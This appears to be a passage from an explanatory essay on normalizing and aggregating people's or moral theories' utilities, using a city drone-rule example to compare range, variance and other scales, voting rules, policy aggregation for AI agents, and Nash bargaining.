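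No resident has changed her mind about A or B. Before E was proposed, switching from A to B lowered a night resident's scaled utility by her whole range, and now it lowers it by half her range. The night residents could respond with a proposal such as a total ban on drones, which has no more chance of winning than E. They score the ban at 10, and the service residents score it at −10.

| Rules on the list | Night range | Service range | Exchange rate | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
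|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | B |
| A to D | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | A |
| A to D, and E | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | B |
| A to D, and a total ban | 10 | 20 | 2 | 6.75 | 5 | A |
| A to D, E and a total ban | 20 | 20 | 1 | 6.75 | 6.5 | A |

The first two rows show that A's original victory already depended on C, a rule nobody would choose. C is the service residents' worst option, which puts A in the middle of their range. Without C and D, range normalization becomes a majority vote, because each resident scores one rule 1 and the other 0. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result without altering the scores people give, and can defend every addition as giving people more choice. Adding a copy of a rule already on the list has no effect, because everyone's best and worst scores stay the same.

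Arrow noticed this in 1951 and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of it, as Gonczarowski and Segev recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2026). Karni and Weymark describe a similar reversal when one person gets a new favourite option, and they too call it arguably unsatisfactory.

The usual reply is to fix the full set of feasible options first. Dhillon and Mertens assume a set broad enough to contain each person's best and worst alternatives, not just the options under discussion. If the city drew up such a list before anyone had seen the scores, the company could not add E to stretch the night residents' scale. But the city could adopt E, so the full list would presumably include it. The city could also ban drones altogether. If the list includes both E and the ban, A wins by only 6.75 to 6.5, but if it includes E without the ban, B wins. Fixing the list in advance prevents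 people from adding options for their effect on the scale, but someone still has to decide what counts as feasible.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give another reason for using a broad set. They distinguish narrow methods, which rescale within each decision, from broad ones, which use a single scale across all the decisions someone might face. They prove that narrow methods can produce cycles. Suppose three residents rank three rules x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If the city decides between two rules at a time, range normalization selects x over y, y over z and z over x, each by two to one. Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to everyone, so a resident with little at stake in a decision has as much influence on it as one with a great deal at stake.

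A broad scale fixes both problems, but it is much harder to use. For each resident, the city would need to know how the drone rules compare with the best and worst decisions it might ever make. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want to say which choice is correct and leave open how people should find it, but a city official needs a way to find it.

Gonczarowski and Segev keep the list short by scaling each person only over the options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those where no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another. On the drone list, the frontier consists of A, B and lotteries between them. Each night resident then scores A at 1 and B at 0, and each service resident does the opposite, so B wins by 5 to 3. Adding E or a total ban makes no difference, because another rule is at least as good for everyone. Gonczarowski and Segev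 derive this scale from six axioms and show that changing one of them leads back to relative utilitarianism. The change concerns whether options that everyone could improve on may set the bottom of someone's scale.

In the drone example, this scaling removes the residents' strength of preference, so with only A and B on the frontier, the scores count how many residents prefer each rule. Adding an option that is on the frontier can also still change the winner. Suppose a new rule extends the night ban into the evening but keeps the wide area, and the night residents score it at 11 and the service residents at 0. The night range becomes 11 and the service range 10, and A beats B by about 5.23 to 5, while the new rule gets 3.

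### Power from two-level preferences

Scaling can also give more weight to people who sort options into acceptable and unacceptable, with little difference within each group, than to people who see many shades between their best and their worst. A broad list makes this problem worse. The night residents sort rules into two such groups. If a service resident spaces 20 rules evenly between 0 and 1, two neighbouring rules differ by only 1/19 for her. They differ by a full point for a night resident who finds one acceptable and the other not, so his preference would outweigh those of 18 such service residents who all disagreed with him.

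Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who gives 1 per cent credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent to a bounded form of utilitarianism. The best outcome on the utilitarian scale is ten billion happy lives, and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes lying as wrong under the ban as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism.

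Suppose her family has four members and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian scale then spans 20 billion lives, so saving four of them is worth 4 divided by 20 billion, or 0.0000000002. Lying scores 1 lower than telling the truth on the other scale, which counts for 0.01 at 1 per cent credence. The ban therefore outweighs her family by about 50 million to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that she should tell the truth even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the ban would still outweigh her family by about 50 to one. They call this result incredible and reject range normalization because of it.

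The ban on lying prevails in this case only because the scale is broad. If Sophie rescaled the two theories over only her choice at the door, each would give 1 to one option and 0 to the other, and lying would win by 0.99 to 0.01. A set broad enough to include everyone's extremes therefore prevents manipulation of the list but also lets the ban prevail. An official who wants to avoid both problems has to give up either the fixed list or scaling from worst to best.

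Whether range normalization gives everyone an equal say depends on how we measure influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest measuring how far a theory's scores are from those of a theory that scores all options the same, and so could never affect a decision. If the distance is the largest gap between the two theories' scores for any option, equal distances mean equal ranges, and range normalization gives everyone an equal say. If every option's gap counts, a theory that scores each option either best or worst is further away than a graded theory with the same range, so range normalization gives it more say. They prefer this second kind of distance, but admit that it isn't obviously the correct one.

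The example is also less decisive for people than for theories. Few would want a theory that is almost certainly false to determine what Sophie does. But if one resident in a hundred finds a rule intolerable, some would say she should be able to outweigh many neighbours with mild preferences, since rights exist to give people that protection. Range normalization gives her this power whether she objects to a drone at her bedroom window or only to the colour of its lights.

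### Exaggeration

The easiest way to gain the influence of a two-level preference is to falsely score every option at the top or bottom of the scale. Range normalization does prevent the crudest exaggeration, because multiplying all of one's scores by ten has no effect. But it can't detect a false middle score, and if two service residents give A a 0 instead of a 5, B wins. The night residents can't respond by exaggerating their own scores, because they already use only the ends of the scale.

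A voter who expects a close contest between two options does best to score the one she prefers at the top and the other at the bottom. Anything in between leaves some of her influence unused. If everyone did this, each ballot would sort the options into two groups, and the totals would no longer reflect how strong people's preferences are. Exaggerating can hurt her when a third option could win. A service resident who scores A at 0, the same as C, gives up her chance to help A beat C. In the drone example she can ignore this, because C cannot beat A.

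Asking about lotteries does not remove the incentive to misreport. A service resident can falsely claim that she would give up A for a 10 per cent chance of B, and she risks nothing by doing so unless the city might really hold that lottery.

It is hard to say how often people do this. The closest evidence comes from range voting, also called evaluative voting, in which voters grade each candidate and the highest total wins. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* reports an experiment in three French cities during the first round of the 2012 presidential election, in which 2,340 of about 5,000 invited voters took part. The ballots did not count towards the election, so voters had little reason to exaggerate.

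*Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* compares voting of this kind with a laboratory experiment in which participants' payments depended on which option won. Behaviour that contradicts strict rationality was very common among the real voters, perhaps because they wanted to express themselves. It also occurred in the laboratory, where self-expression is a less obvious explanation because money was at stake. This suggests that many people do not calculate how to get the most out of their scores. The results do not show what share of people pushed their scores to the ends of the scale, and people with a lot to gain from a drone rule might calculate more carefully.

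The French experiments show that the printed scale changes how people score. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found that voters did not treat scales such as −1 to 1 and 0 to 2 as equivalent, although they are equivalent under the formula because they differ only by a constant. Negative grades had a symbolic power that affected some candidates more than others. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) confirmed with data from the 2017 election that including a negative grade on the form puts polarizing candidates at a disadvantage. A resident who would write −10 for the low night flights on a form that runs from −10 to 10 might not write 0 for them on a form that runs from 0 to 20, and range normalization cannot correct for that.

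## Scaling by the spread of each person's scores

Range normalization uses only a person's highest and lowest scores. A scale can instead use all of her scores by measuring how widely they spread. Philosophers developed scales of this kind for the related problem of how someone should act when she is unsure which moral theory is true.

### From moral theories to people

One widely defended answer is to multiply each theory's score for an option by her credence in the theory (how confident she is that it is true), add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. The calculation has the same form as the city's, with credences in place of headcounts. If the night residents and the service residents were two moral theories, her credences in them would be 3/8 and 5/8.

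Moral theories, like people, have no common unit for scoring outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this problem with average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. Suppose a policy would turn a world of one billion people, each with a wellbeing of 10, into a world of four billion people, each with a wellbeing of 5. The average falls by 5 and the total rises by 10 billion. If the theories are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, a point of average wellbeing counts the same as a point of total wellbeing. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of average utilitarianism should then still choose the policy, because its expected gain under total utilitarianism is 100 million and its expected loss under average utilitarianism is about 5. If the theories are instead scaled to agree about worlds with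 10^100 people, she should reject the policy even if she hardly believes average utilitarianism.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that, in any decision, the best options under each moral theory should be treated as equally good and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalization applied to theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues share his aim of giving theories equal influence but look for a better formula.

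Equal say is easier to justify for people than for theories. A city can wrong a resident by letting her neighbours' scores drown out hers, but a theory has no interests, so nobody can be unfair to it. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, it seems right for the scale to reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they disagree with one another about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They still recommend it when the scale serves as a fairness device or a convention.

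In another respect, people are harder to handle than theories, because residents fill in their own forms and can exaggerate, while a theory's scores follow from the theory.

### Six scales for the same residents

Suppose a person gives n options the scores u_1 to u_n, with mean m and median d. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose three measures of how widely the scores spread:

- standard deviation = √( Σ (u_k − m)² / n )
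- mean absolute deviation from the median = Σ |u_k − d| / n
- mean absolute difference = the average of |u_j − u_k| over all pairs of options

We can use each measure as a scale by dividing each person's scores by their own spread. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation gives everyone the same variance.

The night residents score the four drone rules at 10, 0, 10 and 0. Every score is 5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 5. The service residents' scores of 5, 10, 0 and 5 are 0, 5, 5 and 0 away from their mean, so their standard deviation is √(50/4), or about 3.54. A night point is worth 3.54/5, or about 0.71, of a service point. That is below the tipping point of 0.83, so B wins by 50 to about 46, measured in service points. The service residents gain from their two middling scores, which reduce their spread and so increase the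 weight of each of their points.

| Scale | Night residents | Service residents | Exchange rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1 | A |
| Mean to minimum | 5 | 5 | 1 | A |
| Maximum to mean | 5 | 5 | 1 | A |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 3.54 | 0.71 | B |
| Median deviation | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean difference | 6.67 | 5 | 0.75 | B |

Sen's alternative to the worst-to-best scale is equivalent to the mean-to-minimum scale when everyone scores the same number of options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli also suggested a scale as an objection, using the maximum-to-mean scale to show that choosing the range was arbitrary.

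Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some of these scales fail simple tests of even-handedness. Suppose one resident scores three rules at 10 and one at 0, while another scores three at 0 and one at 10. Their scores are mirror images, so if they have equal say, their points should count equally. The first resident's mean is 7.5, which is 2.5 below her maximum, and the second's is 2.5, which is 7.5 below hers. Under Sepielli's scale the first resident's points therefore count three times as much, and under Sen's scale the second's do. Under the other four scales, the two residents' points count equally.

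Range normalization fails a different test, because it lets a man who sorts 20 rules into acceptable and unacceptable outweigh 18 service residents who space their scores evenly. Variance normalization only sometimes reduces his influence. If he accepts half the rules, he outweighs 11 residents instead of 18. But if he finds only one of the 20 intolerable, his scores vary little, so each of his points gets a large weight and he outweighs 26. A city that adopted variance normalization to limit absolute objections would strengthen those that rule out the fewest rules.

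### Distance from indifference

To choose among the remaining scales, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues return to their measure of influence, which is how far a person's scores are from complete indifference. A resident's four scores are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, and the indifferent residents lie on the line where all four coordinates are equal. For both groups, the nearest point on this line is (5, 5, 5, 5). How far away it is depends on how we measure distance:

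- The straight-line distance is 10 for a night resident and 7.07 for a service resident. Making these equal is variance normalization, and B wins.
- The sum of the gaps is 20 for a night resident and 10 for a service resident. Making these equal is median-deviation normalization, and B wins.
- The largest gap is 5 for both. Making these equal is range normalization, and A wins.

The choice of distance determines how much a resident's scores are scaled down when she has strong views about many options. Moving one score by 1 takes her 1 unit from where she started under all three measures. If she also moves a second score by 1, she is 2 units away by the sum of the gaps, 1.41 by the straight-line distance, and 1 by the largest gap. Range normalization uses the largest gap, so it doesn't scale her scores down further for additional extreme scores.

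Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats every direction in the space alike, though they allow that someone could choose another distance because of mathematical taste.

Their proof also mistakenly equates the straight-line distance with the standard deviation. The distance is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. With four drone rules the factor is 2, so the distances of 10 and 7.07 correspond to standard deviations of 5 and 3.54. The factor is the same for everyone who scores the same list, so it cancels out of the exchange rate. The factor would matter if one resident scored 4 rules and another 16, because equal distances would give the first resident twice the weight that equal variances would. It would also matter for a scale that averages over decisions with different numbers of options, the kind Cotton-Barratt and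 colleagues prefer.

### The chance of tipping a decision

A second argument starts from voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election if every way the others could vote is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues extend this to scores by imagining that we add a tiny amount of weight to one person's scores while knowing nothing about anyone else's.

Her extra weight changes the outcome only if the others are almost tied between two options. If her scores for the two options differ by 10, she can overturn twice as large a lead as someone whose scores differ by 5, so she is twice as likely to tip the decision. Averaged over all pairs of options, her chance is proportional to the mean absolute difference between her scores. For everyone to have the same chance, these mean differences must be equal. For the drone residents, this sets the rate at 0.75.

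Getting one's way matters more in some decisions than in others. For a utilitarian, deciding whether someone gets pricked with a pin matters much less than deciding whether a million people die. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply a person's chance of tipping a decision by how much she gains from tipping it. The chance and the gain are each proportional to the gap between her scores for the two options, so their product is proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of her scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the gain to be measured in the same unit that decides the outcome, and they prove that only variance normalization then gives everybody the same expected gain.

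An official could reasonably prefer the version without stakes, because elections give people an equal chance of deciding the result regardless of how much each voter stands to gain. Both versions assume that, before the scores come in, every option is equally likely to be in a close contest. That is false for the drone rules, because C and D cannot win at any exchange rate. If the official therefore measured influence only over A and B, both versions would give a rate of 0.5.

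Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance normalization is the best of these scales, because it follows from both arguments under what they consider the most natural assumptions. The arguments also show that "neutral" can mean several exact things. If the city gives every resident the same largest gap from indifference, it bans night flights. If it gives them the same chance of tipping the decision, or the same expected gain from tipping it, it allows the flights. Calling a scale neutral therefore doesn't explain why it favours one group of residents over the other.

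### One scale per decision or one for all of them

All these calculations use only the four drone rules. Range normalization can produce cycles if the city applies it to each decision separately, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that the same is true of every scale of this type. Their example has three theories and three options:

| Theory | Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
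| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any such scale gives every theory the same gap between them, so the result depends only on which option each theory ranks higher. With a separate scale for each pair, Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. With one scale for all three options, the totals are 0.9 for X, 1 for Y and 1.1 for Z, so Z wins whenever it is available.

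Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore equalize the expected variance over all the sets of options that someone might face. They weight each set by the probability that the person would assign to it before having any evidence, which philosophers call her fundamental prior. If they used her current probabilities, the scale would change whenever she learned something. She might even have to choose an option knowing that the choice would change the scale in a way that made her regret it.

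People have different priors, so a group would have to agree on one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this creates no new problem, because combining the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already requires a shared set of probabilities. But a city would still have to choose those probabilities, and its choice can decide the winner.

Suppose the city gives B and C a combined probability of q, split evenly, and splits the rest evenly between A and D. The night residents' standard deviation is still 5, while the service residents' is 5√q, because only their scores for B and C differ from their mean. The exchange rate is therefore √q. If all four rules are equally likely, q is 0.5 and the rate is 0.71, but A wins once q exceeds 25/36, about 0.69. No survey or audit could establish whether the city, before it knew anything, was 50 or 75 per cent likely to face B or C.

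### Copies of an option

Counting every rule on the list equally also assigns probabilities, and anyone who can add a new wording of a rule can change them. If the list contains A, D, three nearly identical wordings of B and three of C, six of its eight entries are B or C, so q is 0.75 and the rate is 0.87. A then wins by 51 to 50. With only two wordings each of B and C, the rate would be 0.82, which is too low for A to win.

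Mean-difference normalization also switches to A, with a rate of 0.94, while median-deviation normalization gives a rate of 0.75 and still selects B. Copies do not affect range normalization. The night residents could therefore win under variance normalization by proposing more versions of B, the rule they are trying to defeat.

The city could merge the copies, or divide one rule's weight among them. Either way, it would have to decide when two rules are the same. Two wordings of one ban are clearly the same rule, but bans that start at ten o'clock and half past ten might not be.

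Adding an option that isn't a copy of an existing one can also change the result. If the total ban on drones is added to the four rules, the standard deviations become 4.90 and 6.78, the rate rises to 1.38, and the winner changes from B to A.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these scales with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is less confident in his verdict. In his post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that they found no scale clearly superior to the others in every way. He calls the worst-to-best scale the "dumbest" but finds it has the best formal properties. It is the only scale he considers that ignores copies, a property he calls cloning indifference in *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*.

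Armstrong's biggest worry about variance and mean difference is that irrelevant information can change the scale. Suppose the city will receive one of two applications, with equal probability. One is for night flights, which only the night residents care about, and the other is for a wider area, which only the service residents care about. The city can approve or reject each, which makes four possible policies, and both groups' expected scores have the same standard deviation across them. If the city's answer to the second application can also depend on whether it arrives in black or blue ink, there are eight possible policies. Under four of them, the city approves the second application in one colour but not the other, which gives the service residents a middling expected score. This divides their standard deviation by √2, while the night residents' stays the same. Variance normalization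 then gives each service point 41 per cent more weight.

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets most of these scales as the amount of utility a person would give up to change how a decision is made. The worst-to-best scale is what they would give up to take the decision away from an enemy who wants the worst for them, and the maximum-to-mean scale is what they would give up to take it away from a random process. Variance does not fit this interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post points out that variance has a practical advantage when a system has too many possible actions to list. The system can estimate variance from a sample, but a sample will usually miss the best and worst actions.

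Armstrong also tried to avoid counting options. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he imagines picking one theory at random and letting it decide, then scales each theory by the difference between its best outcome and what it could expect from this lottery. Copies of an option no longer affect the scaling, and neither do options that no theory would choose. The drawback is that a large group's size counts twice, because each member's points get more weight and there are more members to add up. If the night residents would choose A, though they like C just as much, a random resident chooses A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. A night resident then expects 3.75, which is 6.25 below her best, while a service resident expects 8.125, only 1.875 below hers. The exchange rate is 1.875/6.25, or 0.3. Armstrong noticed this problem and found that the obvious fixes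 caused other problems.

According to Armstrong, the only easy case is exact symmetry between the theories, where every method that scales them one at a time gives the same answer.

### Trolley problems in a gridworld

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was an early attempt to build these scales into an AI agent. Its agents used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error to maximize a reward. They moved around a small grid containing versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can stand on a switch that diverts it to a track with one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

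Adding the theories' rewards, weighted by credence, made the agent's behaviour depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Ecoffet and Lehman scored the harm of using the switch at −1 in one version of deontology and at −10 in another. The two versions represent the same preferences, but the agent behaved very differently with each. With variance voting, which divides each theory's scores by their spread, the agent behaved the same way for both.

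Ecoffet and Lehman got a single scale for all decisions by averaging the variance over the situations the agent encounters. This avoids the need for a prior, but the agent's own behaviour then helps to set the scale. The process settled in their experiments, though they also constructed a case in which it could not.

A simplified version with only this one choice shows why the averaging matters. If X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the standard deviation is 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With two people on the track, the agent uses the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84 per cent. With ten people, the threshold falls to 37 per cent. If the scale were set separately for each decision, the threshold would be 50 per cent whether two or ten people were on the track.

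Ecoffet and Lehman compared this with Nash voting, in which each theory has its own network and an equal budget of votes for each episode. The networks learn to vote against each other, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted vote. With one decision per episode, each network put all its votes on the action its theory preferred, so the theory with more credence determined the action however many people were on the track.

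A second experiment added a compromise option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (which utilitarianism favours), do nothing (which deontology favours), or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people. Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences in the two theories were fairly close, while Nash voting almost never did.

Nash voting was not affected when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose. The action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. With five people on the track, and considering only this decision, it raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores from 2 to 140 but that of the deontological scores only from 0.5 to 4.5. When scores are scaled by their spread, utilitarianism's preference for using the switch therefore loses most of its weight, and in many situations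 the agent changed from using the switch to doing nothing. The total ban on drones has the same effect on the residents' scores.

The experiments were small, with two theories, credences fixed by the designers, and one training run for each variant, so the results illustrate how the methods behave but do not measure how reliable they are. Ecoffet and Lehman leave open which method is best. They suggest that the answer may depend on the theories and the setting, and that researchers could instead try to infer a common scale from the choices people make when they are morally uncertain.

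They also derive variance voting from Nash voting. Suppose a theory may only cast votes that are a rescaled copy of its true preferences, and each vote uses up budget equal to its size squared. Using the whole budget then amounts to dividing the scores by their standard deviation. This result depends on the squaring, just as the earlier argument depended on the choice of distance. If a vote used up budget equal to its size, as in the main Nash voting experiments, the same reasoning would lead to dividing by the median deviation.

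Another of their calculations shows why it matters that a city can count its residents but there is no agreed way to count moral theories. Suppose deontology has 40 per cent credence and utilitarianism 60 per cent, each gets a budget in proportion to its credence, and casting votes uses up budget equal to the square of their number. Utilitarianism wins, with √0.6, or 0.77, votes to deontology's √0.4, or 0.63. If a philosopher then divides deontology into two kinds with 20 per cent each, their votes add up to 0.89 and deontology wins, although both kinds agree with the original about this case. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

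### Moral theories in language models

More recent work asks language models to judge cases under several moral theories, but mostly doesn't settle how to scale the theories' scores against each other. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had a group of models score the moral acceptability of each from 0 to 1. The models scored each dilemma separately under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. An algorithm then estimated how reliable each model was and combined the models' scores into one consensus score for each theory.

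Models whose scores stay close to 0 and 1 with little variation have the most influence on this consensus. This may reward clear judgment, but a model that gives middling scores because the cases are hard can lose influence, as voters who give graded scores do under range normalization.

Yuan and colleagues do not add the five theories' scores together. A consensus score is the probability that an action is acceptable under a theory, so a small lie and a murder could both get 0.02 under deontology. Averaging the scores across theories would ignore how much worse the murder is.

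Debate doesn't use numbers, but its result still depends on who takes part. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) staged two debates on a medical dilemma, each between six personas played by language models. The second debate replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser, and the four personas in both debates reached different final positions the second time. With only two debates, some of the change could be variation between runs. If the effect is real, the choice of panel influences the result much as the choice of option set does under variance normalization.

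Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that a theory's credence should depend on the situation and even on the action. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that many people may need. The robot cannot reliably predict how long the insulin shortage will last, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence of utilitarianism when evaluating the insulin option, but not when evaluating the rescue of the patient. They set aside the question of how theories' scores are assigned.

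Szabo and Modgil show that this can violate the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks higher should win. For example, suppose the insulin scores 10 and the patient 9 under utilitarianism, while they score 4 and 3 under deontology. If the credences in utilitarianism and deontology are 0.1 and 0.9 for the insulin but 0.5 each for the patient, the insulin gets 4.6 and the patient gets 6. The robot saves the patient, although the insulin scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil do not see this as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

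Credences that vary by action create a new problem of scale. Adding 100 to both of deontology's scores leaves its preferences the same, but the totals become 94.6 for the insulin and 56 for the patient, and the robot's choice changes. If the credences were the same for both actions, the added constant would raise both totals equally, so the choice would stay the same. Variance normalization fixes only each theory's unit, so a robot designed this way would also need a common zero point for the theories' scores.

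## Using rules that need no common scale

An official who has seen the exchange rate decide between A and B may want a rule that doesn't need one. Voting on rankings and bargaining both seem to offer this, because the result stays the same if one resident doubles all her scores. But each requires another choice, such as how much each vote counts or what happens if talks fail, and that choice can also decide who wins.

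### Counting rankings

Majority voting picks whichever of two options more people prefer. Five of the eight residents prefer B to A, so B wins by 5 to 3. B also beats C by 5 to 3, and it beats D by 5 to 0 because the night residents are indifferent between B and D.

Borda voting turns each ranking into points. With four rules, a resident's first choice gets 3 points, her second 2, her third 1 and her last 0, and tied rules share their points equally. A night resident gives 2.5 points each to A and C, and 0.5 each to B and D. A service resident gives 3 to B, 1.5 each to A and D, and nothing to C. B wins with 16.5 points, against 15 for A, 9 for D and 7.5 for C.

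People's rankings stay the same however cautiously they fill in the city's form, but rankings leave out what the city knows about how strongly people feel. The vote would still be 5 to 3 if night flights made the three residents ill, or if the other five barely cared about deliveries.

Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is itself a judgment about how much each preference should count. For A and B, a majority vote amounts to an exchange rate of 0.5, which is also the rate that range normalization gives when applied to those two rules alone. "One person, one vote" is easier to defend in public than a variance formula, but it is still a fairness argument, and a night resident whose health depends on sleep can object to it.

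Borda voting has its own scale. Every resident gives out six points in total, and each option gets one point less than the one she ranks just above it. Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that scoring rules like this produce "proxy utilities" that are already normalized.

The gap between two rules also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the night residents propose a fifth rule, with a narrow area and flights until eleven. They score it at 5, and the service residents score it at 2. Everybody prefers A to it. It falls between A and B in the night residents' ranking and below both in the service residents' ranking, so it widens the gap between A and B only for the night residents. A now wins by 23 to 21.5. Adding this rule does not affect a majority vote between A and B, although with three or more options majority voting can produce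 a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The night residents could also win under Borda by hiding their ties. If all three rank the original rules A, C, D, B, then A wins by 16.5 to 15. This does them no harm, since they don't care whether they get B or D. The service residents could respond by ranking D above A, which would cut A's total to 14.

### Ranking whole policies

An AI agent that acts over time follows a policy, which sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. There are usually far too many policies for anyone to rank. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting to this problem for the case where the people affected share one model of how the world works but have different reward functions.

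Alamdari and colleagues reject adding up people's reward functions and choosing the policy that scores best on the total, because doubling one person's rewards can change which policy is chosen, although it doesn't change which policy is best for her. A developer who infers people's rewards from their behaviour cannot tell the original rewards from the doubled ones.

A person's ranking of policies can be measured by volume. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action there. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid shape. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume that contains policies she likes no better than that one. Under α-approval, she approves every policy with a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Borda version adds up everyone's ranks instead.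 Rescaling a person's rewards does not change her ranks, so it affects neither count.

We can apply this to the drone rules by letting the city choose a lottery that gives A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. A night resident prefers this lottery to a share 3p² − 2p³ of all possible lotteries over the four rules, and a service resident prefers it to a share 1 − p³/2. Three times the first share plus five times the second is highest at p = 12/17, or about 0.71. If C and D come off the list, the shares become p and 1 − p and the city picks B for certain, so the result still depends on the option set.

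Approval can also leave many lotteries tied. At α = 0.8, all eight residents approve any lottery with p between about 0.71 and 0.74. At α = 0.9, no lottery satisfies both groups, so the five service residents determine the winner, but they approve every p up to about 0.58, and all of these lotteries tie. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues broke ties by choosing the policy with the highest sum of expected returns. For the drone lotteries, this tie-breaker gives p = 0.58 at an exchange rate of 1 and p = 0, meaning B for certain, at a rate of 0.4. The method therefore still needs a common scale to break ties.

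Alamdari and colleagues also look for the policy that maximises the lowest rank anyone gives it. They prove that there is always a policy that each person prefers to at least 1/e, about 37 per cent, of all policies. For the drone residents, the best choice is p ≈ 0.72, which each resident prefers to about 81 per cent of the lotteries. The result would be the same with 300 service residents, because it does not depend on how many people hold each preference.

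Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. The people cared about different warehouses, and each person's penalties were scaled at random. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, the rule that adds rewards produced a Gini index (a measure of inequality, where 0 means perfect equality) of 0.44. Borda voting and the rule that makes the lowest rank as high as possible both produced about 0.02. But they calculated these figures from range-normalized returns. Adding rewards on random scales was bound to do badly by that measure, and they did not test a rule that adds the normalized returns.

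### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory uses the strength of people's preferences but measures each person's gains relative to a fallback, the outcome if they reach no agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback. The same formula works for larger groups.

Let d_i be resident i's utility at the fallback, so that her gain from an outcome x is u_i(x) − d_i. If we replace her utility function with a·u_i + b, her fallback utility becomes a·d_i + b and her gain becomes a·(u_i(x) − d_i). The b cancels, and a multiplies the product of the residents' gains by the same amount for every outcome, so the outcome with the highest product does not change. In a sum, a would multiply only her term, so the outcome with the highest sum can depend on her unit.

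The result still depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the residents cannot agree. Suppose the fallback is D, the current rule. Under a lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of B, a night resident gains 10p and a service resident gains 5p + 10(1 − p) − 5 = 5(1 − p). The product of the gains is (10p)³ × (5(1 − p))⁵, which is highest at p = 3/8, the same chance of A as if a randomly chosen resident decided. If the fallback is instead each person's worst option, a service resident gains 10 − 5p, and the product is highest at p = 3/4. Changing the fallback therefore doubles the night residents' chance of a ban, although nobody's preferences have changed.

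The last column of the table below shows the solution of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives each person the same fraction of the most she could gain.

| Fallback | Chance of A, Nash | Chance of A, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| No drones at all | 1 | 1 |
| Each person's worst of the four rules | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| D | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

In a real negotiation, the fallback usually depends on the law and on who is already operating. If the company needs a permit that the city hasn't granted, the fallback is no drones, so the night residents already have quiet and can insist on A. If the company may fly until the city intervenes, the fallback is B, and the service residents have no reason to accept anything else.

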